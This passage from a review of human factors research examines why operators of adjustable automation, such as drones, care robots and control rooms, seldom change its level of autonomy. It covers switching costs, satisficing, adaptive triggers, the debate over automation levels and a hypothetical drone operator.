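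This reluctance may be sensible. One would expect a threshold in an operator who knows that switching takes effort and doesn't want to reverse every decision a minute later. Gao and Lee link a higher threshold to important, complex or risky decisions, which deserve longer thought. But the same threshold would also describe an operator who is simply slow to act.

Leaving the control alone can also be clearly a mistake. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a 2021 paper, notes that failures of automation lower trust much more than successes raise it. Operators can see how well some automation is working even when they aren't relying on it, but they can judge other kinds only while it is switched on. Gao and Lee simulated both. After the automation had recovered from a fault, the simulated operators returned to it much less readily when they could judge it only by using it, because once they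 had stopped using it they could not find out that it worked again.

Dzindolet and colleagues describe an even plainer case. Participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each judgment, they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own.

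The effort of switching can't justify this choice, since relying on the detector took no more effort than relying on oneself. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of the experiments said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Participants made this choice once, after the work was over, rather than adjusting a level control during it, but it shows that people can reject automation for reasons unrelated to a sensible weighing of drawbacks.

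### Good enough

People may also leave a control alone because they are satisficing, which means keeping a way of working that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, applied this idea to drivers using adaptive cruise control. In their model, a driver weighs how well the current way of driving works against its drawbacks or risks. The driver has no need to change anything while the balance is acceptable.

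Goodrich and Boer distinguish between changes a driver has to make and changes a driver could make. When traffic suddenly slows, someone cruising at a steady speed has to do something else. Someone following a slow lorry can overtake it, but may be content to stay behind it for miles. If operators satisfice, they should change the level of autonomy mostly when something goes wrong, and much less often when a change would only improve things.

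A small study of a home-care robot fits this pattern fairly well. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people, most of them with a technical background, to play a caregiver visiting an older person through a robot with a camera and screen. At the low level of automation, they drove the robot themselves, and it slowed near obstacles. They could steer by pointing with the mouse at the floor in the video or by clicking arrow buttons. At the high level, they clicked a place on a map or the name of a room, and the robot found its own way there.

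About four participants stayed with the arrows when driving the robot themselves. The researchers had included the arrows mainly as a fallback for simple moves such as backing up, and thought the other controls could have worked better. They describe this as satisficing, since the arrows were familiar and presumably good enough. They didn't test whether these four would have done better with the mouse. The participants were also choosing an input method, so their habit is only indirect evidence about level selectors.

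Many participants in the same study did change the level. When they started at the high level and were free to drop to the low one, 12 of the 20 did so, about twice per trial on average. Three switched during a simple task, which was to find the resident, exchange greetings and return to the charger. Nine switched during a harder task that included checking the front door and the kitchen tap and looking for things on the floor that the resident might trip over.

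Most of their reasons involved a problem. The robot had got stuck, stopped in the wrong position or gone somewhere unexpected, or the participant had given it a wrong instruction or feared a collision. Six of the 12 returned to the high level after dealing with the problem, and the other six kept moving between levels until the task was done. Some found that it suited them to send the robot to a room automatically and then control it by hand to look around.

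Switching also took very little effort. Clicking on the video picture cancelled the automatic journey and gave the participant control, and clicking on the map started a new journey. Participants didn't have to open a menu or announce a change of level. This is what one would expect from Kirlik's argument, although the study had no version with a slow selector to compare. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the effort of switching may still explain why most people didn't switch during the simple task. It is at least as likely that they had no reason to, because the robot was performing well enough.

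### The cost over months

The main objection to the argument is that a choice that is sensible in any given minute can still be a poor one over months of work. Suppose that in the drone example every busy spell lasts 12 seconds, and that a new operator needs the original six seconds to work the selector but would need only three after using it 20 times. Each of the first 20 uses loses 3 points, so the operator has good reason to avoid every one of them, and therefore never gets faster. But 20 more uses would win back the 60 points lost, and every use after that would be a net gain.

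An operator who leaves the drone at (c) for months may get slower at flying it by hand, and one who never uses (c) doesn't learn when to trust it. A calculation about the next few seconds leaves out both problems.

Kirlik has a partial reply. His model identifies the strategy that yields the most on average over an indefinitely long run, rather than the best choice for the next minute. He expected skilled operators to move gradually towards good strategies as they find out what works, and did not claim that they work these out in their heads. If even an operator with this much experience would gain nothing from switching, he saw little case for building the aid that way.

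This answers the objection when operators often see the results of their choices. A pilot who loses eight seconds on the map several times an hour will soon learn whether it was worth it. It works much less well for loss of skill or rare faults, because an operator may go years without the experience that would teach them to act differently. It also fails where people can judge the automation only while using it. Kirlik's model holds the time to engage the aid fixed within each calculation, so it doesn't count the value of getting faster.

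It is probably unfair to rely on the operator's judgement about costs of this kind in the middle of a mission. Kirlik notes that an organisation can set the strategy instead. A drone unit that wants its operators to stay in practice can schedule an hour of manual flying every week, which is safer than hoping that someone with twelve aircraft in the air will decide to fly one by hand.

### Cut the cost or remove the control

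If leaving the control alone is often right, reminding operators to use it will do little good. Designers should either make switching easier or remove the control.

Before building a system, designers can estimate how long the operator's busy spells last and how long a change of level takes. Kirlik thought that making these estimates first would almost certainly have led to a better autopilot. With urgent typing, where each second of delay lost five points, switching was worthwhile in his model only if the pilot could engage the autopilot in about a second. The pilot might have managed that with a single button that sent the helicopter on towards its last destination, but not by placing a cursor on a map.

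Changing the level takes even less effort when the change is built into something the operator is about to do anyway, as supporters of delegation advise and as the home-care robot's controls allowed. For example, a drone operator who takes hold of the steering control has already shown that they want to fly by hand. A standing rule, such as moving every drone to (c) whenever the operator has more than six in the air, can make deciding easier. While the automation is off, the display can show how it would be performing, so that an operator who stopped using it after a fault can see when it has recovered.

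If the busy spells are nearly always too short for even a fast switch to be worthwhile, the designer should choose a fixed level and leave out the selector. In the helicopter experiment, with an engagement time of eight seconds, a pilot who stayed in whichever mode suited them better would have given up less than 2 percent of the points available. The operator should still be able to stop the automation or take over in an emergency, because that control is valuable even if it is rarely used.

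## The view that people forget, so the system should act

An operator can also leave the level unchanged because they don't think to change it. This is most likely in a crisis. Moving the drones from (b), where each waits for consent, to (c), where each acts unless vetoed, would save the most work when the storm reaches all twelve at once. But the operator is then reading twelve route requests and has no attention to spare for the selector.

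The engineer William Rouse concluded in 1988 that the aid will quite likely have to start the change, rather than "the human whose excess task demands have created a situation requiring aiding" (quoted in Prinzel, 2003, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, a review for NASA). This is the central argument for adaptive automation.

Rouse and Kirlik both assume a busy operator, but Kirlik concludes that changing the level of autonomy is often not worth doing, while Rouse concludes that something other than the operator should do it. Both can be right about the same situation, because a change that isn't worth eight seconds of a pilot's time may be worth making if it takes none.

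### Forgetting, not noticing and misjudging

"People forget" covers three different failures. An operator may not remember that the control exists, may not notice that it is time to use it, or may misjudge their own workload or skill.

In 1987, John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, then researchers at IBM, described something close to forgetting the control, which they called "the paradox of the active user". People would save time in the long run by learning more about their software, but they are too busy using it for the immediate job. They also treat a new system as if it worked like the one they already know. A drone operator who learned to approve detours one at a time may go on doing so for the same reasons. Unlike someone who is satisficing, this operator has no other method in mind. But Carroll and Rosson were writing about people learning office software, so the paradox applies more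 to a control that people never properly learned than to one they trained on and then forgot in a crisis.

Failing to notice the occasion is a problem of prospective memory, psychologists' term for remembering to do something later while busy with something else. In a typical experiment by Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel, participants work on a memory task and must also press a key whenever a certain word appears. People generally do this better when the main task already draws their attention to the cue. An intention such as "switch to (c) when more than six drones are in the storm" has no such cue, since the number can rise from five to seven while the operator is reading a fuel warning.

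People can miss even a visible cue. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment by Durlach with a military map display. Participants detected 79 percent of changes in an icon's position, but only 37 percent when something distracting, such as a window closing, happened at the same time. Operators at a busy control station face distractions like this all day.

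Operators can also fail to take work back at the right time. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes a pilot study in which the computer took over a monitoring task when performance dropped, but the operator had to decide when to resume it. Participants relied heavily on the automation, and Montgomery infers that they tended to leave it on. They may have forgotten about it or been happy to let it continue.

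Operators may also think about the control but decide wrongly because they misjudge themselves. The people who chose to be paid for their own answers rather than a much better detector's misjudged their skill in this way. People also find it hard to judge their own workload. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, by Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995), participants did a tracking task while managing resources and monitoring several displays. When the computer took over the tracking, they managed resources better and monitored more accurately, though more slowly. They also reported less workload, but their fatigue grew just as much as when they tracked by hand. Someone who decides when to use automation by how busy they feel could therefore overlook how tired they are.

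The three failures need different remedies. More practice or a more prominent selector helps an operator who has forgotten the control, and an alert helps one who hasn't noticed that it is time to use it. An alert may do nothing for an operator who wrongly believes they are coping, because they will dismiss it.

### The trained participants who did switch

The experiments by Harris and colleagues also produced results that fit this view poorly. In some periods, participants could switch the tracking task between manual and automatic to control their workload. Those with seven hours of training did switch back and forth, and they performed better than when they had only manual or only automatic tracking. Harris and colleagues took this as support for leaving the choice to the operator.

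So people handling several tasks can remember a control and use it well, at least after some practice. The result is less informative about an operator who needs the selector once a month, in an emergency, because these participants switched regularly and had little chance to forget it. They did better than two fixed arrangements, but that does not show that they switched at the best moments.

Some operators who don't switch may have remembered the control and chosen not to use it. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. Their own participants reported more workload when they had to switch the automation on themselves. A reminder would not change a preference for manual control, and it would give operators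 one more thing to deal with.

### What can trigger a change

If the system is to act, it needs a trigger. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) classifies triggers into four basic types, which designers can also combine. Later writers use this classification.

| Trigger | What would move the drones from (b) to (c) | Main weakness |
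|---|---|---|
| Event | A storm warning for the area | The designer has to foresee the event, and the operator may be coping well |
| Measured performance | Two route requests left unanswered | The change comes only after performance has dropped |
| Model of the task or operator | A forecast, based on the flight plans, of eight requests in the next two minutes | The forecast may be wrong |
| Bodily signals | Brain activity typical of high workload | The operator has to wear sensors, and the signals are noisy |

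An event trigger is the easiest kind to build and predict. In one design for combat aircraft, starting a particular kind of attack run switches on all the aircraft's defences. The pilot can learn this rule before take-off, so the change is less surprising.

A system that uses a model can act before anything has gone wrong. *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques from the Laboratory* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2007) notes that earlier "associate" programs, which assisted pilots, inferred the pilot's intentions mainly from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. More recently, *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* describes a simulation of a person's thinking that predicts their future performance. Software that assigns tasks within a team could use the simulation to estimate whether a struggling member would recover if it took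 away one task.

Performance is easy to record in some jobs, but Dorneich and colleagues point out that a trigger based on performance is only as reliable as the measurement. Performance is hard to measure in supervisory control, where an operator who has touched nothing for two minutes may be following every drone closely or may have lost track of them all.

Parasuraman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving operators something extra to detect. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot in a simulated reconnaissance mission. They had six seconds to identify each target the drone found, and had to decide whether to reroute the robot when it stopped at an obstacle. They also answered radio calls and watched for an icon changing position on a map. In one condition, an automatic aid identified the drone's targets throughout. In another, it came on only if the participant's detection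 rate for the map changes had fallen below a threshold.

Both forms of help improved detection and situation awareness and reduced workload compared with manual work. The aid that came on only when needed improved detection and reduced workload more than the one that was always on. This is good evidence that more automation isn't always better. But participants couldn't switch the aid on or off themselves, so the experiment can't show that they would have missed the right moment to do it.

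The timing of a change in automation may matter only when workload is very low or very high. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001), in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive task allocation improved performance only under those conditions. If so, a well-designed trigger would do nothing when workload is moderate.

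### A trigger based on brain signals

Bodily signals are appealing because a computer can read them continuously, even while the operator sits still. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) built a trigger based on such signals into a realistic air traffic control simulator in Toulouse. Twelve student controllers near the end of three years' training wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG).

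The system first had to learn what high workload looked like in each person. Every student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. A program then picked out the features of the signal that best separated the two, using theta waves at the front of the head and alpha waves further back. In earlier studies, theta activity had tended to rise and alpha activity to fall as tasks got harder. Each selected feature received a weight, so that at any moment

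workload score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + a constant

Every eighth of a second, the program calculated this score from the previous two seconds of signal, and it averaged the scores over 30 seconds. It set a threshold for each student to catch as much of the hard traffic as possible while raising few false alarms during the easy traffic. In tests on the calibration data, before the averaging, it classified the traffic correctly about 75 percent of the time.

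When the average rose above the threshold, the radar screen showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, drew a shrinking box around aircraft at risk of collision, and hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector. When the average fell back, the screen returned to normal.

Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the trigger connected and one without. Both scenarios began with five minutes of easy traffic and ended with five minutes of hard traffic. The help came on more often during hard traffic. The workload index was lower with the trigger connected during hard traffic, but no different during easy traffic. The students also completed their actions faster, after an adjustment for the number of aircraft they handled.

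Aricò and colleagues conclude that the system worked and that the students' own ratings confirmed the drop in workload. The students did rate their workload lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The significant results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.045, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for the seven comparisons the researchers made.

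A bigger problem is that the trigger was compared only with a screen that never offered the help, so the gains may come mostly from the four display changes rather than from the use of brain signals. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a screen that always gave the help, or one that gave it at random times. The changes also affected only what the controllers saw and left all the decisions to them, which is a milder step than moving a drone from (b) to (c).

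Because the index is averaged over 30 seconds, it would work better as a trigger when traffic builds up over several minutes than during a short burst of work. If workload jumps suddenly and the threshold lies halfway between the easy and hard scores, the average takes about 15 seconds to reach it. By then, most of the typing sessions in Kirlik's helicopter experiment would have been over.

### How many false prompts are too many

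A system that detects an occasion to change its level of autonomy can prompt the operator instead of making the change itself. Whether prompts help depends heavily on how often they are wrong, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that on 20 occasions in a month, moving the drones to (c) would gain 25 points each time. Without prompts, the operator moves them on 20 percent of those occasions. With a prompt on every occasion, the operator moves them on 60 percent, but each false prompt interrupts the operator and loses 4 points.

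| Arrangement | Occasions acted on | Points gained | Points lost to false prompts | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Prompts, 30 of them false | 12 | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Prompts, 60 of them false | 12 | 300 | 240 | 60 |

Prompting triples the number of useful changes in both of the lower rows, but in the last row it leaves the operator worse off overall. Prompting does more harm than good when there are more than 50 false prompts, or two and a half for every real occasion to change the level of autonomy.

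That may sound like a generous allowance, but a trigger can easily exceed it when real occasions are rare. Suppose the 20 occasions are scattered among 200 busy spells, and the trigger judges 75 percent of spells correctly, whether or not a change is needed. It detects 15 of the occasions and misses five, and it also produces 45 false prompts. The operator acts on nine of the 15, plus one of the five that came without a prompt, and gains 250 points. The false prompts lose 180, which leaves 70, less than the 100 points the operator would have had with no prompts at all. A trigger that is right 90 percent of the time would leave 208. (The Toulouse index was probably more accurate after averaging than the 75 percent from calibration, so this isn't an estimate of how well it would do.)

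The calculation also assumes that people keep responding at the same rate. If 30 false prompts a month made the operator impatient, and they acted on 45 percent of real occasions instead of 60, the net would drop from 180 to 105, eliminating almost all the benefit.

A system that made the change itself would catch all 20 occasions and gain 500 points. A false change would probably do more damage than a false prompt, because the operator has to notice it and undo it. If 30 false changes lose 10 points each, the net gain is 200 points, slightly better than prompting. If they lose 20 each, there is a net loss of 100. Whether the system should act therefore depends on how much harm a false change does.

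Prompts could also help researchers find out why people don't use a control. Operators who forgot about the control should use it when reminded, while those who decided it wasn't worth the trouble should keep ignoring it. But operators who misjudge their own workload will ignore the prompt too, so researchers would still have to check whether the people who declined did as well as those who accepted.

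### Surprise and authority

The standard objection to adaptive automation is that unrequested changes surprise people and make it unclear who is in charge. Prinzel quotes Billings and Woods, who warned in 1994 that automation that adapts itself is "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to carry out their responsibility for safety.

If the drone's operator doesn't respond, the drone can take a detour at (c) but not at (b). If the system switches the drone to (c) because the operator seems overloaded, the operator is still responsible for the flight, but under a rule they didn't choose and may not have noticed.

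Montgomery found similar errors in a simpler task. Students kept the water in two reservoirs within limits while watching a set of gauges, which the computer could take over. When the computer started the handover, a higher proportion of the students' responses were mode errors, which here meant pressing keys for gauges that the computer was already handling. The proportion was highest when the computer both took over the gauges and gave them back. Prinzel also acknowledges studies in which adaptive automation surprised people and left them performing worse when they returned to manual work.

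Supporters of adaptive automation reply that careful design can reduce these problems. In Montgomery's second experiment, the computer signalled the operator to make the change instead of making it and then announcing it, and the proportion of mode errors fell. Montgomery also tried a trigger that activated only if performance kept changing after crossing the threshold. This improved performance without heavy use of the automation, but results on the secondary task were slightly worse.

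The NASA project that Prinzel describes has a stricter limit, under which automation would start a change only when doing nothing would endanger safety. The example is a prototype system for the F-16D fighter that takes over to stop the aircraft hitting the ground. For less urgent cases, the project favours aids that make a task easier, together with training. Prinzel reports that pilots trained to recognise and manage their own lapses of attention benefited more from adaptive automation than untrained pilots, and had a lower workload.

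These replies address the concern about surprise better than the concern about authority. No pilot wants to fly into the ground, so the F-16D system does what the pilot would have chosen. Moving twelve drones to (c) is more debatable, since an operator might reasonably prefer slow detours to unchecked ones. The operator could keep control of that decision by choosing the trigger before the mission, when there is time to think. The system would then make the change in the storm by following the operator's rule, and the display should show clearly that the rule has taken effect.

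## The view that levels are the wrong thing to adjust

Better selectors, prompts and automatic triggers help only if the level is worth changing, and some researchers doubt that it is. As the storm closes in, the drone's operator may be wondering whether the drone has enough fuel for a detour, or whether it will stray into the northern valley, where a rescue helicopter is working. The operator can't settle either question by choosing between (b) and (c) on a selector. On this view, operators think about tasks, places and limits, and they ignore the selector because its options don't match any decision they face.

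### What a level leaves out

Human factors specialists have long used lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" to divide work between the two. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this method can't make people and automation work well together, because automation changes the work and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

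The same criticism applies to levels. At (b), the operator answers the drone's requests. At (c), the drone doesn't wait for an answer, so the operator has to spot a bad detour and veto it in time. These are different jobs, and someone who is good at answering requests may be poor at spotting bad detours.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, object that "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had abilities they seldom used, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them in detail. A level selector changes only self-directedness. The drone is no better at judging storms at (c) than at (b), so the operator must already know whether it can be trusted with the decision.

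Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher" on the scale. They cite a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, in which the board advised the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over definitions of levels. The board's reason was that a mission consists of many changing functions, often running at once, and a person and computer can divide the work differently in each.

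Most of this criticism is about using levels to plan and develop machines. Neither Bradshaw and colleagues nor the board tested a selector with operators, so the claim that operators would have no use for one is an inference.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report on flight-deck systems by Abbott and colleagues. Several airlines at first had policies that defined levels of automation as a rigid hierarchy. They found that no such hierarchy existed in practice, because pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so they changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

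Operators in the IMPACT trials likewise preferred to call plays from the map, where they could see the places involved. But independent settings give operators more to keep track of, as the Air Force laboratory found with linked jobs.

### Coactive design on one task

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) propose in *Coactive Design* that designers start from how people and robots depend on each other. The designer lists the steps of a task and works out who can do each one and how the other could help. The designer then decides what each must be able to see, predict and direct for that help to work. The next table applies the method to the drone, with invented entries.

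| Step | Who can do it | How the other can help | What the design must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the storm | The drone, from weather reports | The operator has heard from a ground crew that the wind has shifted | The operator sees where the drone places the storm's edge and can redraw it |
| Choose a detour | Either, but the drone is faster | The operator knows about the rescue helicopter | The operator sees the route before the drone turns and can close off an area |
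| Fly the detour | The drone | The operator can judge whether a late arrival still matters | The operator can predict the arrival time and fuel left, and can call the drone back |
| Photograph people on roofs | Neither alone: the drone holds the camera steady, and the operator recognises people | Each supplies what the other lacks | The operator can point to a roof, and the drone can warn that it must leave soon |

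A selector for (b) and (c) deals with only part of the second row, because it sets whether the drone waits for consent but gives the operator no way to tell the drone about the helicopter. The operator can do that by closing off the northern valley, which is just as useful at (b) as at (c). After that, the operator may have no further reason to change the level.

Coactive design resembles Miller's delegation, but it puts more weight on what the operator and the system need from each other while the task is under way.

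Earlier, Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, called for observability, so that people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability, so that they can easily redirect it when they see a need. The evidence for making automation more visible is mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual components, but not in a third experiment, where it carried out procedures. A drone that plans and flies its own detours is more like the automation in that third experiment.

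Coactive design also assumes that the operator has time to help. With twelve drones in the storm, an operator who knows about the helicopter may still not get to the map before a drone turns north. The designer therefore has to decide whether a drone waits or acts when nobody responds, and that is a choice of autonomy level.

### Whether levels predict performance

Even if operators don't think in levels, designers might still need them to predict how well people will perform. The main evidence that levels allow such predictions is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues. It pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two amounts of automation. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and measured how closely the two orders agreed. A score of 1 means the results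 always rose with automation, −1 that they always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

As automation rose, performance tended to improve when the automation worked (average score 0.51) and worsen when people had to take over after it failed (−0.34). This trade-off is known as the lumberjack effect. It was much sharper in the six experiments that went from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them, with scores of 0.68 and −0.90. Workload and awareness of the situation both tended to fall as automation rose, though less consistently.

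Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of these were laboratory studies and that only four had participants who weren't students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four studies' scores for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which average about 0.05, far below 0.51. This is a good reason not to assume that the benefits seen in students will carry over to professionals.

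The same four studies provide very little evidence about failures. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance on the main task after the automation failed, and it found no effect. Onnasch and colleagues found that participants' expertise didn't alter the trade-off, but four studies are too few to test this well.

### The nuclear control-room results

Jamieson and Skraaning draw their own evidence from simulators of nuclear control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed four earlier experiments.

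For the oldest study, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by how automated and how complex they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification by measuring how often the plant's automatic devices acted and for how long. Their formulas disagreed with one another and with the experts, and almost any classification turned out to be possible. This is a serious problem for summarizing a whole plant's automation in one number. It matters less for a single rule on a single task, such as whether a drone waits for consent, because that doesn't have to be calculated.

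In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power, and operators who weren't used to such automation stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing and narrowed them down to 17 probable cases. After experts studied these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

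The other two experiments, both from 2002, automated the written procedures that crews follow. In one, automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Participants could choose not to use the automated procedures, which may have hidden an effect. The presentation also describes the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is hard to know how well the result applies to professional operators.

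Jamieson and Skraaning later published the last experiment as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. Their awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. The overall test for awareness was only just significant (p = 0.05).

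Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four authors had worked on the meta-analysis. Their most important objection is that a valve in the plant failed, but the automation that helped the crews through their procedures kept working throughout. More help from a working system could easily improve the handling of a faulty valve, and the lumberjack effect doesn't predict otherwise.

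They also object that the experiment had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. The awareness test asked which readings were important, and an experienced operator may know that without having noticed their values. But the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since the crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

These objections are strong enough that the experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But the point about the valve needs qualifying, because the faults in the Idaho chemical plant were also in equipment, and people there recovered more slowly with more automation. The results may differ because the automation in Idaho was running the pumps that failed, while in the nuclear simulator it was helping crews with procedures. If so, a designer needs to know what the automation was doing as well as how much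 of it there was, which is close to what the critics of levels argue.

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that levels did predict some outcomes in a complex control environment. People reported less workload as the level rose, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and their performance varied least at the highest level. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in real workplaces, which seems right, given how few experiments have tested professionals.

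None of this settles whether operators should have a level selector, because the experiments compared amounts of automation that researchers had set. If the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms, leaving the level alone may do serious harm, even if the selector doesn't match how operators think. If the effect doesn't hold there, ignoring the selector may do little harm.

### Kaber's defence

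David Kaber, who has studied levels for many years, agrees that the evidence is inconsistent. But in a 2018 paper that Jamieson and Skraaning answer, he defended levels as handy for designers and the best that human factors researchers have to offer, and argued that people should be reluctant to discard them without a replacement. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for more detailed descriptions of how people respond to different levels, which designers could use to build fuller frameworks. He offers the SAE scale for cars as an example of a framework to develop further.

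Jamieson and Skraaning reply that after 65 years of imprecise predictions, the concept itself is probably at fault, and that finer categories won't fix it. They add that levels gave them no useful guidance on how a crew should run a highly automated nuclear plant, such as whether one operator should deal with the automation or the whole crew should share the job.

Kaber's case for levels is stronger than this exchange suggests. Levels give designers, regulators and operators shared terms for important differences, such as whether the drone stops or goes ahead when the operator doesn't respond. They also produce predictions that experiments can contradict. Jamieson and Skraaning could argue against the lumberjack effect only because it predicts a particular pattern of results. Advice to support interdependence is sensible, but it is harder to say what result would show it to be wrong.

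Other defenders make more modest claims for the concept. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as one of several design choices made for each function, and allows it to change over time as needs change. That answers much of the objection to using a single number for a whole system, but leaves open whether the operator would want to change the level.

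### What this view predicts about non-use

If the critics are right, operators will seldom use a general selector for the level of autonomy, even when it is quick and they know it well, and reminders will make little difference. During the same shift, they will often redirect a drone, close off an area or take over one subsystem. When researchers ask why, operators will talk about things like a helicopter or the fuel, and seldom about how much autonomy the drone should have.

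A fair test would give trained operators a selector for (b) and (c) and a map tool for marking where a drone may detour without asking. Both should be equally prominent and take about three seconds to use. If operators used the map tool often and ignored the selector, neither the effort of switching nor forgetfulness would easily explain the difference. If operators regularly moved the selector as conditions changed, and said they did so to give the drone more or less authority, that would count against the critics.

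That could well happen in a bad storm. An operator facing twelve route requests may want the drones to stop sending them, and (c) is that choice. The critics' account is much more convincing when the operator knows something about a particular place or task than when the problem is the number of decisions.

Earlier experiments don't settle whether levels are the wrong thing to adjust. Most people who drove the home-care robot changed its level, which seems to contradict the critics. But they did it by clicking on a map or a picture, so a critic could say they were choosing a place rather than a level. A critic could say something similar about almost any level control that people turn out to use. To test the view properly, researchers would have to decide before the experiment which controls count as levels.

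## How often operators change the level, and the reasons they give

The four views offer possible explanations for why operators leave the level alone, but how often operators change it varies a lot. People rarely changed a setting in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, but most of the home-care robot's drivers changed its level. The claim that operators seldom change the level therefore needs testing, and simply counting switches is a poor way to test it.

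A count of zero switches doesn't show whether the operator needed to change the level. An operator who keeps the drones at (b) through a clear day has no reason to switch. Another who keeps them at (b) while a storm produces route requests faster than anyone can read them probably should have moved to (c).

### Three measures of use

Three measures together separate these cases.

- **Switches per hour** is the number of times the operator changes the level, divided by the length of the trial in hours.
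- **Share of time at each level** is the time spent at a level, divided by the length of the trial.
- **Share of useful occasions taken** starts from the moments when a different level becomes better than the current one. It is the proportion of those moments at which the operator makes the change.

Suppose an operator starts a one-hour flight at level (b). The storm brings four rushes of route requests, in minutes 5 to 10, 20 to 30, 35 to 40 and 50 to 60. Level (c) would be better during each rush, and level (b) would be better between them. The operator switches to (c) at minute 20, returns to (b) at minute 30, then switches to (c) again at minute 50 and stays there until landing.

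This operator switched levels three times per hour and spent 33 percent of the time at level (c) and 67 percent at level (b). Switching would have been useful on five occasions, at the start of each rush and at the return to quiet at minute 30. The operator switched on three of them, or 60 percent, and missed the rushes at minutes 5 and 35.

Someone who flew the same hour at (c) throughout would have made no switches and missed four chances to go back to (b), one in each quiet spell. On a clear day at (b) there are no useful occasions, so the third measure is undefined, and recording it as zero would be a mistake.

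The third measure is the most informative, but it is also the hardest to get because someone has to decide which level would have been better. If they decide afterwards, knowing how the flight went, they will probably find missed occasions to change the level that nobody could have spotted at the time. Researchers can avoid this by building the occasions into the trial.

Researchers who count switches also have to decide what qualifies as one. Braking usually cancels cruise control, whether or not the driver was thinking about automation. The count would also include switches that do harm. In earlier work on search robots, Marble and colleagues noticed that operators often overrode correct moves because they wrongly thought the robot was heading away from its goal.

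### A robot that people switched every 42 seconds

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) designed their experiment to include occasions for changing the level of autonomy. Their participants drove a simulated robot through a small maze and back. At the manual level they steered with a joystick, using the view from the robot's camera. At the autonomous level they clicked on a map and the robot drove itself to that point. Twenty-four people took part, and 23 produced usable data.

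In one stretch of the maze, noise added to the robot's laser scanner made autonomous driving worse. In another, the operator had to look at ten cards, each showing two solid objects, and say whether the objects were identical or mirror images. This made manual driving worse. The robot passed through each stretch twice.

Everyone drove the course three times: once by hand, once on autonomous, and once with a joypad button that switched between the two whenever they liked. (On the autonomous run, the experimenters let people take over briefly if the robot got stuck.)

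| Average result | Manual | Autonomous | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
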